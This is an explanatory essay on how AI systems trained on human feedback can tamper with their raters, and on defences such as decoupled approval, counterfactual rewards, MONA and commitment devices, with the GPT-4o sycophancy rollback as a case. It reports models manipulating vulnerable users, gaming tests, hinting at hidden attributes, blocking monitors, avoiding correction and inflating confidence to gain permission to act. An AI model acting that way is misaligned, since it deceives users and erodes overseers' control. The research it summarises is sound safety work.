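Two remedies helped only partly. Mixing in safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the filter stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

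The researchers designed these simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the study doesn't show how often real users would reward it. OpenAI's GPT-4o update the following April, which made the model flatter users, was a milder case in a real product. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. Withholding information about the rater is therefore a partial defence, but it also prevents personalisation, which is one reason to train on user feedback.

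### Asking about an action the AI didn't take

A rater in a generous mood will overrate whatever they judge next. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose asking the rater about a different action from the one the AI carries out. In each round, the AI draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one and asks the rater about the other. The rating reinforces or discourages only the action the rater was asked about. The rater also judges that action's long-term consequences, so the AI can maximise the next rating without planning for later ones.

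Suppose doing a task deserves a rating of 1. Charming the rater deserves 0, but adds 10 to the next rating. The AI currently does each half the time. The table shows the average rating for each action.

| Action | Rated after the AI takes it | Decoupled, charm raises every rating | Decoupled, charm raises only ratings of charm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Charm the rater | 10 | 5 | 5 |

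In the middle column, charm adds 5 on average to each rating, so it cancels out and the task keeps its true lead of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering doesn't change the average training update if it adds the same amount to every action's rating.

The last column breaks that condition. They call an action self-aggrandising if it raises ratings specifically for itself, and they suspect that the method still works when such actions are rare. The example supports this, since charm wins only if the AI uses it more than 10 per cent of the time. A chatbot that teaches people to enjoy flattery would be self-aggrandising. A more basic difficulty with chatbots is that a rater has to read an answer to judge it, so the answer can persuade the rater even if the AI never gives it to a user.

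The researchers tested the method in a 3D game where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks in the game represents the agent's feedback, so the agent can falsify the feedback by moving a block.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
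| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The tampering detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time. Switching to approval without planning ahead produced most of the improvement. With this change, the agent stopped seeking out the blocks but still moved a block if it happened to pass one. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from it.

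The agent trained with decoupled approval earned about 7 per cent less return than the one trained with secure rewards, though the two also used different training algorithms. The gap would probably be larger with human raters. In this experiment, a neural network that had already learned the game from the true rewards gave the approval, and training took roughly 100 million steps. A person could not make nearly that many judgements, and would have to imagine the consequences of actions the agent did not take.

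### Learning a goal that the AI can't choose

An AI that learns its goal from feedback can influence which goal it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, compare it to a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine 1. If the child knows that the mother will say banking and the father medicine, it can determine its goal by deciding which parent to ask.

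Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if nothing the learner does can change, on average, the goal it will learn. It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts outside the learner's control, so that feedback only reveals those facts. That would be true if the parents always agreed.

An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the AI can arrange for its goal to be that its own side loses. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the AI reverses the goal.

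With a riggable process, an AI may even do something that is worse under every possible goal. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1. The child still asks her, because it then gets 9 as a banker, whereas asking the father would get it 1 as a doctor. But a child whose goal was already fixed, as either banker or doctor, would be better off not asking her.

### Using the feedback people would have given

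Any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the AI pursues the goal it would have learned under some fixed default behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an AI must maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour's time, so it can write its own function and put it there. If it must instead maximise the function that would have been in the envelope had the AI never been switched on, changing the contents gains it nothing.

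They tested the idea on a small grid with the parents at different distances, counting the mother's answer as correct. When the parents' answers were independent and equally likely to be either career, an ordinary learner asked the father because he was nearer. It expected a reward of 5.2 but averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard. A learner that pursued what the mother would have said walked further to ask her and averaged 5.0. In another test, both parents would have said medicine. The ordinary learner avoided asking, which left both careers possible as goals, and pursued the banker's money.

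On this grid, the rule's only drawback was a longer walk, because the researchers supplied the default behaviour, the possible worlds and the definition of asking. In practice, the main difficulty is settling these beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Protecting the goal from the AI's influence therefore makes the goal harder for people to correct.

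Everitt and colleagues identify the same problem in what they call counterfactual reward functions. The AI may ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under the default behaviour. For example, a chatbot might ignore users' objections to a new habit because the default version would never have shown them that habit. The AI also still has an incentive to find out what people would have said, which could lead it to interrogate them. And it needs a good causal model of how people give feedback, which may take a lot of resources to learn and use.

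One alternative is to have the AI judge each plan by its current reward function and ignore the possibility that the function will change. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent is first rewarded for collecting rocks, but will get the intended reward for collecting diamonds if it meets the user. An agent that foresees this correction avoids the user so that it can keep collecting rocks. One that ignores the possibility neither avoids the user nor alters the reward function, and ends up collecting diamonds. However, it can't prepare for a correction, so it may move rocks into place and then have to remove them.

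None of these methods can recover preferences from feedback that no longer reflects them. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way, and does so without regard to what the person wants, the person's behaviour reveals nothing about their preferences. The manipulator could also be someone else's AI, so removing one AI's incentive to tamper doesn't protect its raters from another. In Ward's example, two people each have an AI that makes vaccines, and one AI poisons the other person so that they can't tell their own AI which vaccine they prefer.

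### Approval before the outcome

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives early actions credit for rewards that arrive later, so an AI can learn to rig a later evaluation. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes that credit. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each step only on the reward for that step. An overseer provides guidance about the future by scoring how useful each step looks, without seeing what it leads to.

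The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them, and it was rewarded for both correct tests and passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Under MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on the separate tests.

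The second environment involved loan applications. The model first summarised an application, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the model's decisions, and it scored about as well as is possible without that information.

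The penalty had little effect on this result. When the researchers accidentally reversed it, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, the ordinary model still hinted instead. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment was a grid where an agent pushes a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and scored with two boxes, but the MONA agent didn't. When the overseer's approval was noisy, the agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task reliably, but this also made it more likely to block the camera.

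MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on outcomes, so the overseer can't use some of the best evidence about whether a step was good. Farquhar and colleagues relaxed this rule in the loan task by having a frozen model make the decision from each summary and basing approval on the result. The model that wrote the summaries learned to signal nationality to the frozen model, and the hacking returned. MONA therefore relies on overseers ignoring results that may be readily available, which people may not be able to do.

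MONA also prevents an AI from learning good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and experts at first thought was a blunder. They considered this loss too great to justify using MONA on the systems of early 2025, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

In the diagram, MONA removes the arrows from an answer to the ratings of later answers. A chatbot would no longer gain by slowly lowering a user's standards, but it could still gain by flattering the user in the answer being rated. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest combining MONA with other methods for judging single steps.

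### When the best reward exaggerates

Even if ratings are honest, a reward model that copies them exactly may not be the best one to train on, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens the policy's response to the reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* works out how the reward provider should account for this.

Suppose a model answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Using these values as rewards, with a penalty strength of 1, raises the neutral reply's share to only 23 per cent and gives the user an average value of 1.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise the share to 69 per cent and the average value to 1.69.

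Larger rewards push the model further from its starting point, which risks incoherent text and reward hacking, so the paper puts a ceiling on them. It proves that, apart from ties, the best reward under a given ceiling is the maximum for answers above a threshold and zero for answers below it. The threshold is the average value the user ends up with. Making an answer more common raises that average if the answer is better than average and lowers it if the answer is worse, so the provider should push each answer up or down as far as the ceiling allows. Only part of the gain in the political example comes from a wider range of rewards, since rewards of 0 and 2 still give the user an average of 1.45 under a ceiling of 2.

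In practice the researchers smooth the jump at the threshold, because small errors near it could otherwise flip an answer's reward. They tested the smoothed version on two language models with about 8 billion parameters, using it to steer the models during text generation without retraining them. It gave a higher average reward than the raw reward model in all six comparisons, for example 3.33 against 3.23. GPT-4 rated the answers produced with the smoothed version as equal or better in 59 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the setting. Because ties count as successes, two identical methods would score above 50 per cent.

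This method does nothing to stop an AI from influencing the rater, because it takes the user's learned preferences as given. If persuasion inflates an answer's rating enough to put it above the threshold, the answer gets the maximum reward. The exaggeration that overcomes a model's bias can therefore also strengthen the effects of tampering.

### How far these rules resemble discounting

Frankel and Kartik's evaluator gives less weight to a score because people can inflate it. Each of the rules against tampering similarly excludes informative evidence that the AI can influence.

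| Rule | Evidence it gives up | Result in tests | Remaining opening for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| External reward instead of self-grades | The model's opinion of its own work | Inflation on summaries falls from 0.92 to 0.55 | Any influence over the external scorer |
| Decoupled approval | Ratings of the action the AI took | Return of 13.7, against 14.8 with secure rewards | Actions that raise ratings of themselves |
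| Counterfactual reward | Feedback that people wouldn't have given under the default behaviour | True reward of 5.0, against 2.45 for an ordinary learner | Pressing people for information |
| MONA | Outcomes | Less reward in training, but better programs | Persuasion within a single step |

Decoupled approval closely parallels Frankel and Kartik's model, in which uniform gaming does no harm. Similarly, decoupling cancels tampering that raises every rating by the same amount. In both cases, the harm comes from distortion that favours some over others.

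But giving ratings less weight, as Frankel and Kartik's evaluator would, may not reduce tampering. In the example of the charmed rater, halving every reward turns 1 and 10 into 0.5 and 5, so charming the rater still earns the higher reward. Lower weights deter people because gaming takes effort, but a trained model can repeat a persuasive phrase with almost no effort. Lower rewards do make the penalty for moving away from the starting model relatively stronger, but that holds back good changes as well as bad ones.

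Diluting bad feedback with good feedback can also fail. Williams and colleagues' model could identify vulnerable users and treat them differently, so honest ratings from the other 98 per cent of users didn't protect the vulnerable ones.

The two problems also differ in whether the evaluator can later detect its errors. Gaming a credit score doesn't change whether the borrower repays, so the lender eventually learns how well its rule worked. If a chatbot has changed its raters' standards, new ratings will agree with the reward model and the evaluator will see no error. How much accuracy a rule loses then depends on whether the raters' old or new standards count as correct, which the ratings alone can't show.

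Even perfect ratings from raters whom nobody can influence wouldn't guarantee an honest model. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine training an AI to answer questions about the weather, including some about sunshine, which its developers can't observe. One model might report its own best guess, while another might predict which answer the developers would mark as correct. If the developers mark every answer correctly during training, both models get full marks. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest model, though such a method might still do so most of the time. After training, the two models would answer differently on questions where the developers' judgement is wrong.

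## Can human feedback be committed in advance at all?

The rules against tampering work only if someone follows them, and human feedback can depart from them at three levels. A rater may judge the same answer differently next month, or be swayed by something they were told to ignore. The reward model or written rubric that stands in for the raters may change. The developer, who controls both, may replace either at any time. A bank with a published cut-off mainly has the last problem, because a computer applies the cut-off the same way every time.

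### Why a good rule looks worse later

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explain why even a well-meaning rule-maker will want to drop a rule. Suppose a government wants no houses on a flood plain. If people knew it would never build flood defences, they wouldn't build there. But once the houses exist, the best course is to protect them, and people who foresee this build anyway. Patents have the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

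Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is best when its author makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even though the author's goals haven't changed. At the start, the author considers both a later policy's direct effect and its effect on what people do in anticipation. By the time the policy is due, people have already acted, so only the direct effect still matters.

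In Kydland and Prescott's model of inflation, unemployment falls below its natural rate only if inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 5 per cent and each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The government wants to minimise inflation squared plus four times unemployment.

| Government's choice | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
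|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a promise of no inflation | 0% | 0% | 5% | 20 |
| Breaks the promise by surprise | 0% | 2% | 3% | 16 |
| Breaks it as everyone expected | 2% | 2% | 5% | 24 |

The evaluator in the inspection game faced the same temptation when a check was due. The table shows that a government with discretion can choose zero inflation but can't make people expect it. The earlier argument against fixed rules in monetary policy didn't account for this. Fischer (1988) notes that the case for rules looked weak until 1977, because a government with discretion could always adopt whatever policy a rule would prescribe.

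A developer could face this problem with confident answers. Suppose models have learned to bluff, so the developer stops rewarding a confident tone. The models then bluff less, and most of the remaining confident answers are right. Confidence is now a good sign of quality in new ratings, so the developer is tempted to reward it again.

### How steady are raters?

People often disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 repeats. They did so 74 per cent of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

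More ratings can reduce this kind of unsteadiness. If a person picks their usual side with the same probability each time, 68 per cent agreement implies a probability of about 80 per cent. The majority of five independent judgements would then match their usual side 94 per cent of the time.

But some scores may not reflect a settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who scored the same bland reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases.

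These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The less consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Averaging doesn't help if everyone's standards move together. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for such a shift on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Visitors can pick a winner, call a tie or say both answers are bad. They used 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that never changed.

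For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues think that people's standards rose as they got used to better AI. The researchers could track voters only by network address, which several people may share. They also didn't have the text of the prompts, but controlling for the prompts' language, topic and difficulty didn't remove the trend.

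The ranking of the models was much steadier. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model in each pair won as often at the end as at the beginning. A developer who wants feedback to keep its meaning should therefore ask which of two answers is better, not whether one answer is good. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so its meaning may well drift.

Chen and colleagues also removed most of the drift. They used votes on other models to estimate how much harsher voters became each month, and correcting for this cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could do something similar by mixing old answers in with the new ones that raters see. This would also help detect tampering. The answers in an old pair don't change, so if raters used to prefer the plain one and now prefer the flattering one, the raters must have changed.

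Freezing a set of ratings is also risky because people's judgments may change. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds included the same human-written idea. Between rounds, the team tuned an automatic selector to the first ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second round. The apparent improvement in these ideas disappeared once the team corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea.

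That correction rests on an average rise of 0.44 points out of 10, which could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that standards rose. The study gives better support for writing priorities down. Individual scores for the same idea changed a lot, but the importance researchers attached to originality, feasibility and other criteria stayed about the same. A rubric could fix those priorities while the developer keeps recalibrating the scores.

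### Can raters ignore what they have seen?

Many gaming-resistant rules require the evaluator to disregard something. A computer can do this by giving a feature a weight of zero, but a person who has read a charming answer can't erase it from memory. Judges have long asked something similar of jurors, telling them to disregard inadmissible evidence they have already heard. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* reports two studies in which the standard instruction did not significantly change the odds of a not guilty verdict. Psychologists still debate whether jurors are unable or unwilling to disregard the evidence.

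People sometimes don't remember the instruction. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, a quarter of the mock jurors whom the judge warned about misinformation didn't remember the warning.

Instructions can sometimes change how people judge evidence. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* cites an analysis of 150 earlier results, in which instructions had an average correlation of only 0.07 with jurors' behaviour. But the New Jersey instruction, a detailed warning about eyewitness memory, did make jurors rely much less on weak identifications. It did so by making them more sceptical in general, not better at telling weak testimony from strong. If a developer warned raters about flattery, the raters might similarly mark down friendly answers that were correct.

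Raters may not know what swayed them, either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the next page presented the rejected answer as their choice. They missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and some praised the rejected answer for qualities it didn't have. Asking raters for their reasons is therefore a poor way to check whether they followed a rule. The swaps came after the participants had chosen, so the study doesn't show that their choices were arbitrary.

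Hiding the evidence, as Braverman and Garg's noisy test did, is probably safer than asking raters to ignore it. A developer could have a program strip out compliments or rewrite answers in a uniform tone before anyone rates them. But the developer would then learn less about tone, which users may reasonably care about.

AI judges can't easily replace human ones. Wu also tested fifteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, by having them choose an answer and then challenging the choice. Nine of them almost always detected the error when he calmly attributed the wrong choice to them. But when he stated the choice correctly and pressed them to change it, the typical model did so 91 per cent of the time. Newer models may change their answers less often under pressure.

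### Raters with aims of their own

Even a steady rater may have a reason to give a dishonest verdict. Suppose an AI treats ratings as honest reports of how much the rater values each outcome, and picks the plan with the highest expected value using its own probabilities. One plan is certain to produce an outcome worth 4 to the rater. The other produces an outcome worth 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The AI puts the chance of success at 60 per cent, while the rater puts it at 30 per cent.

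If the rater reports the 10 honestly, the AI picks the risky plan, which she thinks is worth only 3 on average. If she says 6 instead, the AI values the risky plan at 3.6 and picks the safe one. An AI that expected this would correct for it, and she would then understate further, so there may be no point where both stop adjusting. Committing to honesty is better for her if the AI usually judges the odds better than she does. If the chance really is 60 per cent, understating gets her 4 instead of an average of 6.

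Choosing the standard after seeing the work also lets an evaluator exploit the person who did it. For example, a video platform might decide how to score each post only after it is up, while a creator will leave unless posting brings in at least 1 on average. The platform can mix scores worth 2 with scores worth 0 so that they average exactly 1, just enough to keep the creator from leaving. A creator who learns by trial and error may keep posting for a long time, although one who understood the policy would gain nothing by staying and would leave if the average dropped at all.

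When there are several raters, each can also try to outweigh the others. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and a developer who picks the answer with the higher total value.

| | Value to rater 1 | Value to rater 2 | Total if both are honest | Total if rater 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
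| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Rater 1 pretends to dislike the feature of answer A that rater 2 likes, so A appears worth nothing to rater 1. The developer switches to B. Rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5.

A method is strategyproof if honest reporting is best for every rater, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case. For ten raters, that is a loss of at least 90 per cent. The proof uses a result from voting theory, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater's preferences or choose between two fixed options. In the worst case, everyone else dislikes what that rater wants, or both options are nearly worthless.

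The loss shrinks if the developer can vary each feature of the answers independently and accepts a rule that is only approximately strategyproof. The researchers propose estimating how much each rater values each feature, then taking the median across raters for each feature. If three raters want weights of 2, 5 and 9, and the third claims to want 100, the median stays at 5, while the average would rise from 5.3 to 35.7.

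The median method approaches the best possible result when there are enough raters and each gives enough ratings. But one part of its error bound grows in proportion to the number of raters and falls only with the square root of the number of ratings per rater. If the number of raters doubles, each must therefore give about four times as many ratings to keep that part constant.

A commitment to use the median is itself time-inconsistent. The developer's goal in this model is the highest average value, so once everyone has reported honestly, it would do better to average their weights. If raters expect the developer to switch, they again have a reason to exaggerate. The researchers have no data on how often raters misreport. Paid raters with no interest in the product probably have little reason to, while users rating answers about politics may have more.

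### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users is an example of failure at the developer level. OpenAI's published standard, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change in the update, including the new signal from users' clicks, had looked beneficial by itself.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the users' reactions. It gave more weight to the users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

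The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up clicks, and a model trained to earn clicks will tend to do well on a test that counts them. The favourable result also shows why restraint is hard for a company with competitors, since holding back the update meant denying users something they appeared to want.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

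In its first account, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its second, it promised to block future launches over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good. OpenAI withdrew the update with its new weighting of the clicks, but it didn't promise in either account to stop training on them. Long-term satisfaction is harder to raise with a single compliment, but a chatbot could still raise it by changing what users want. Both accounts are OpenAI's own, and the company called its explanation an early assessment and didn't separate the effects of the individual changes.

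### What could hold a developer to its rule?

The Model Spec didn't prevent the update, because no launch test checked compliance with the part about sycophancy. A commitment device binds a developer only if somebody would notice a breach and the developer would lose something as a result. The table shows, in general terms, whether the main candidate devices meet these two conditions.

| Device | Who could notice a breach | What a breach would cost |
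|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | Staff, or auditors who can confirm which file the training used | Little, unless a contract or law sets a penalty |
| Published rubric or constitution | Users, if the model's answers plainly conflict with it | Reputation |
| Automatic check that blocks a launch | Staff and anyone else who can read the logs | Someone must take responsibility for overriding it |
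| Outside auditor | The auditor, as far as its access goes | A bad report, if the auditor is free to publish |
| Pledge not to train on a certain signal | Staff who handle the training data | Reputation, if the breach becomes known |

A frozen reward model is the easiest of these to verify. The developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the file, which would no longer match if anyone altered the file. But the fingerprint can't show that training used only that file, so an auditor would need to see the training run. A pledge is the hardest to verify from outside. If a model becomes more flattering, an outsider can't tell from that alone whether the developer trained on clicks or its paid raters like flattery.

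An auditor who checks only a reward model's accuracy could miss a serious breach. Wu trained reward models on human comparisons after randomly reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10 per cent lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. With half reversed, the labels contained no information, and using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random. Even then, the scores the reward model gave to the picked answers rose with the number of answers available, so training would have appeared to be working.

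Publishing an exact standard also gives a model a target. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that states how confident it is and may act without approval if its confidence reaches a threshold. Its training penalises the squared gap between stated confidence and the true chance of success. Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent and the true chance is 70 per cent. Overstating by ten points adds a penalty of 0.1², or 0.01, so the AI will overstate if permission to act is worth more than that. The overseer can therefore keep to the announced threshold and still get inflated reports.

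### A commitment that nobody can see

A developer may be determined to keep its rule but unable to prove that it is. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, asks how much such determination helps in contracts. In his main example, a company offers an investor an interest rate and the investor decides how much to lend. When the loan is due, the company can repay it or default. If it defaults, a court gives its assets to the investor. A company with more assets has more to lose by defaulting, so its promise to repay is more credible.

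Suppose a strong company has assets of 0.75 and a weak one has 0.24. If the investor can see the assets, Li's formulas give the following results.

| Company | Interest rate | Loan | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, assets visible | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Weak, assets visible | 20% | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Either, assets hidden | 20% | 0.2 | 0.16 |

If the investor trusted any offer of 50 per cent while the assets were hidden, the weak company would make that offer, borrow 0.5 and default, gaining 0.76. The investor foresees this, and Li proves that both companies end up with the terms the weak one would get if everyone knew it was weak.

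The investor can't keep partly trusting an offer that strong companies honour and weak ones don't, and lending a moderate amount in response, because a company that intends to repay could then offer slightly less interest. A company that intends to default never pays the interest, so it gains nothing from a lower rate and loses by getting a smaller loan. The investor can therefore infer that the new offer is sincere and stop trusting the old one.

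This step depends on investors drawing that inference from an unexpected offer. The result also concerns a single deal, and Li notes that earlier studies of repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion. A record of kept promises may therefore make commitment possible, even though a hidden intention can't.

By analogy, if outsiders can't tell a developer that would never train on clicks from one that would start as soon as growth slowed, they will trust the first no more than the second. Evidence helps only if it rules out the weakest case. Li applies this to credit ratings, where each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest borrower in its band. Likewise, if a safety certificate had a low bar, outsiders would trust every holder only as much as a developer that barely passed.

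The analogy fits people better than it fits a model in training. Training adjusts a model according to the rewards it receives, so a frozen reward model shapes the model being trained whether or not that model believes the freeze will last. Such a belief starts to matter when a model reasons about its grader, but it always matters for raters deciding whether to be honest.

### When to change the rule

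A developer that could never change its rule would be stuck with its mistakes. For example, a strict freeze on the new reward signals would have prevented OpenAI's rollback, which was a good decision. But it is hard to tell whether a rule is wrong or only looks wrong because it is working.

In Frankel and Kartik's worked case, the evaluator commits to a weight of 0.590, and breaking that commitment once would reduce its loss by 0.031. If people then stopped believing in the commitment and the weight drifted to the fixed point, the evaluator's loss would be about 0.028 higher in every later round. Breaking the commitment is therefore a mistake if the rule will be used for at least two more rounds.

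Suppose the evaluator expected gaming but nobody does any. The right weight is then 1, and keeping it at 0.590 loses 0.168 every round. Correcting the rule avoids that loss in each later round, and the gain per round is more than five times the one-time gain from breaking a good rule.

The evaluator can tell whether people are gaming the rule as expected if it works out in advance what weight a regression on the new data would suggest. That weight would be about 0.74 if they are and 1 if nobody is. The evaluator can therefore announce that it will keep the rule if the result is near 0.74 and revise it if the result is close to 1. Kydland and Prescott allow rules that depend on observable events, as long as the evaluator fixes the dependence in advance. But a single patient party, such as a policy that could plan across training rounds, might hold back from gaming until the weight went up.

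A developer could write the revision clause so that it can drop a feedback signal at once but add one only after a delay and an independent test. Dropping a signal can't create a new way to game the reward, although it can make the remaining signals matter more. Under such a clause, OpenAI could have rolled back its update just as quickly, but would have needed a test for sycophancy before training on the clicks. The delay would also have held up some useful evidence, since OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.
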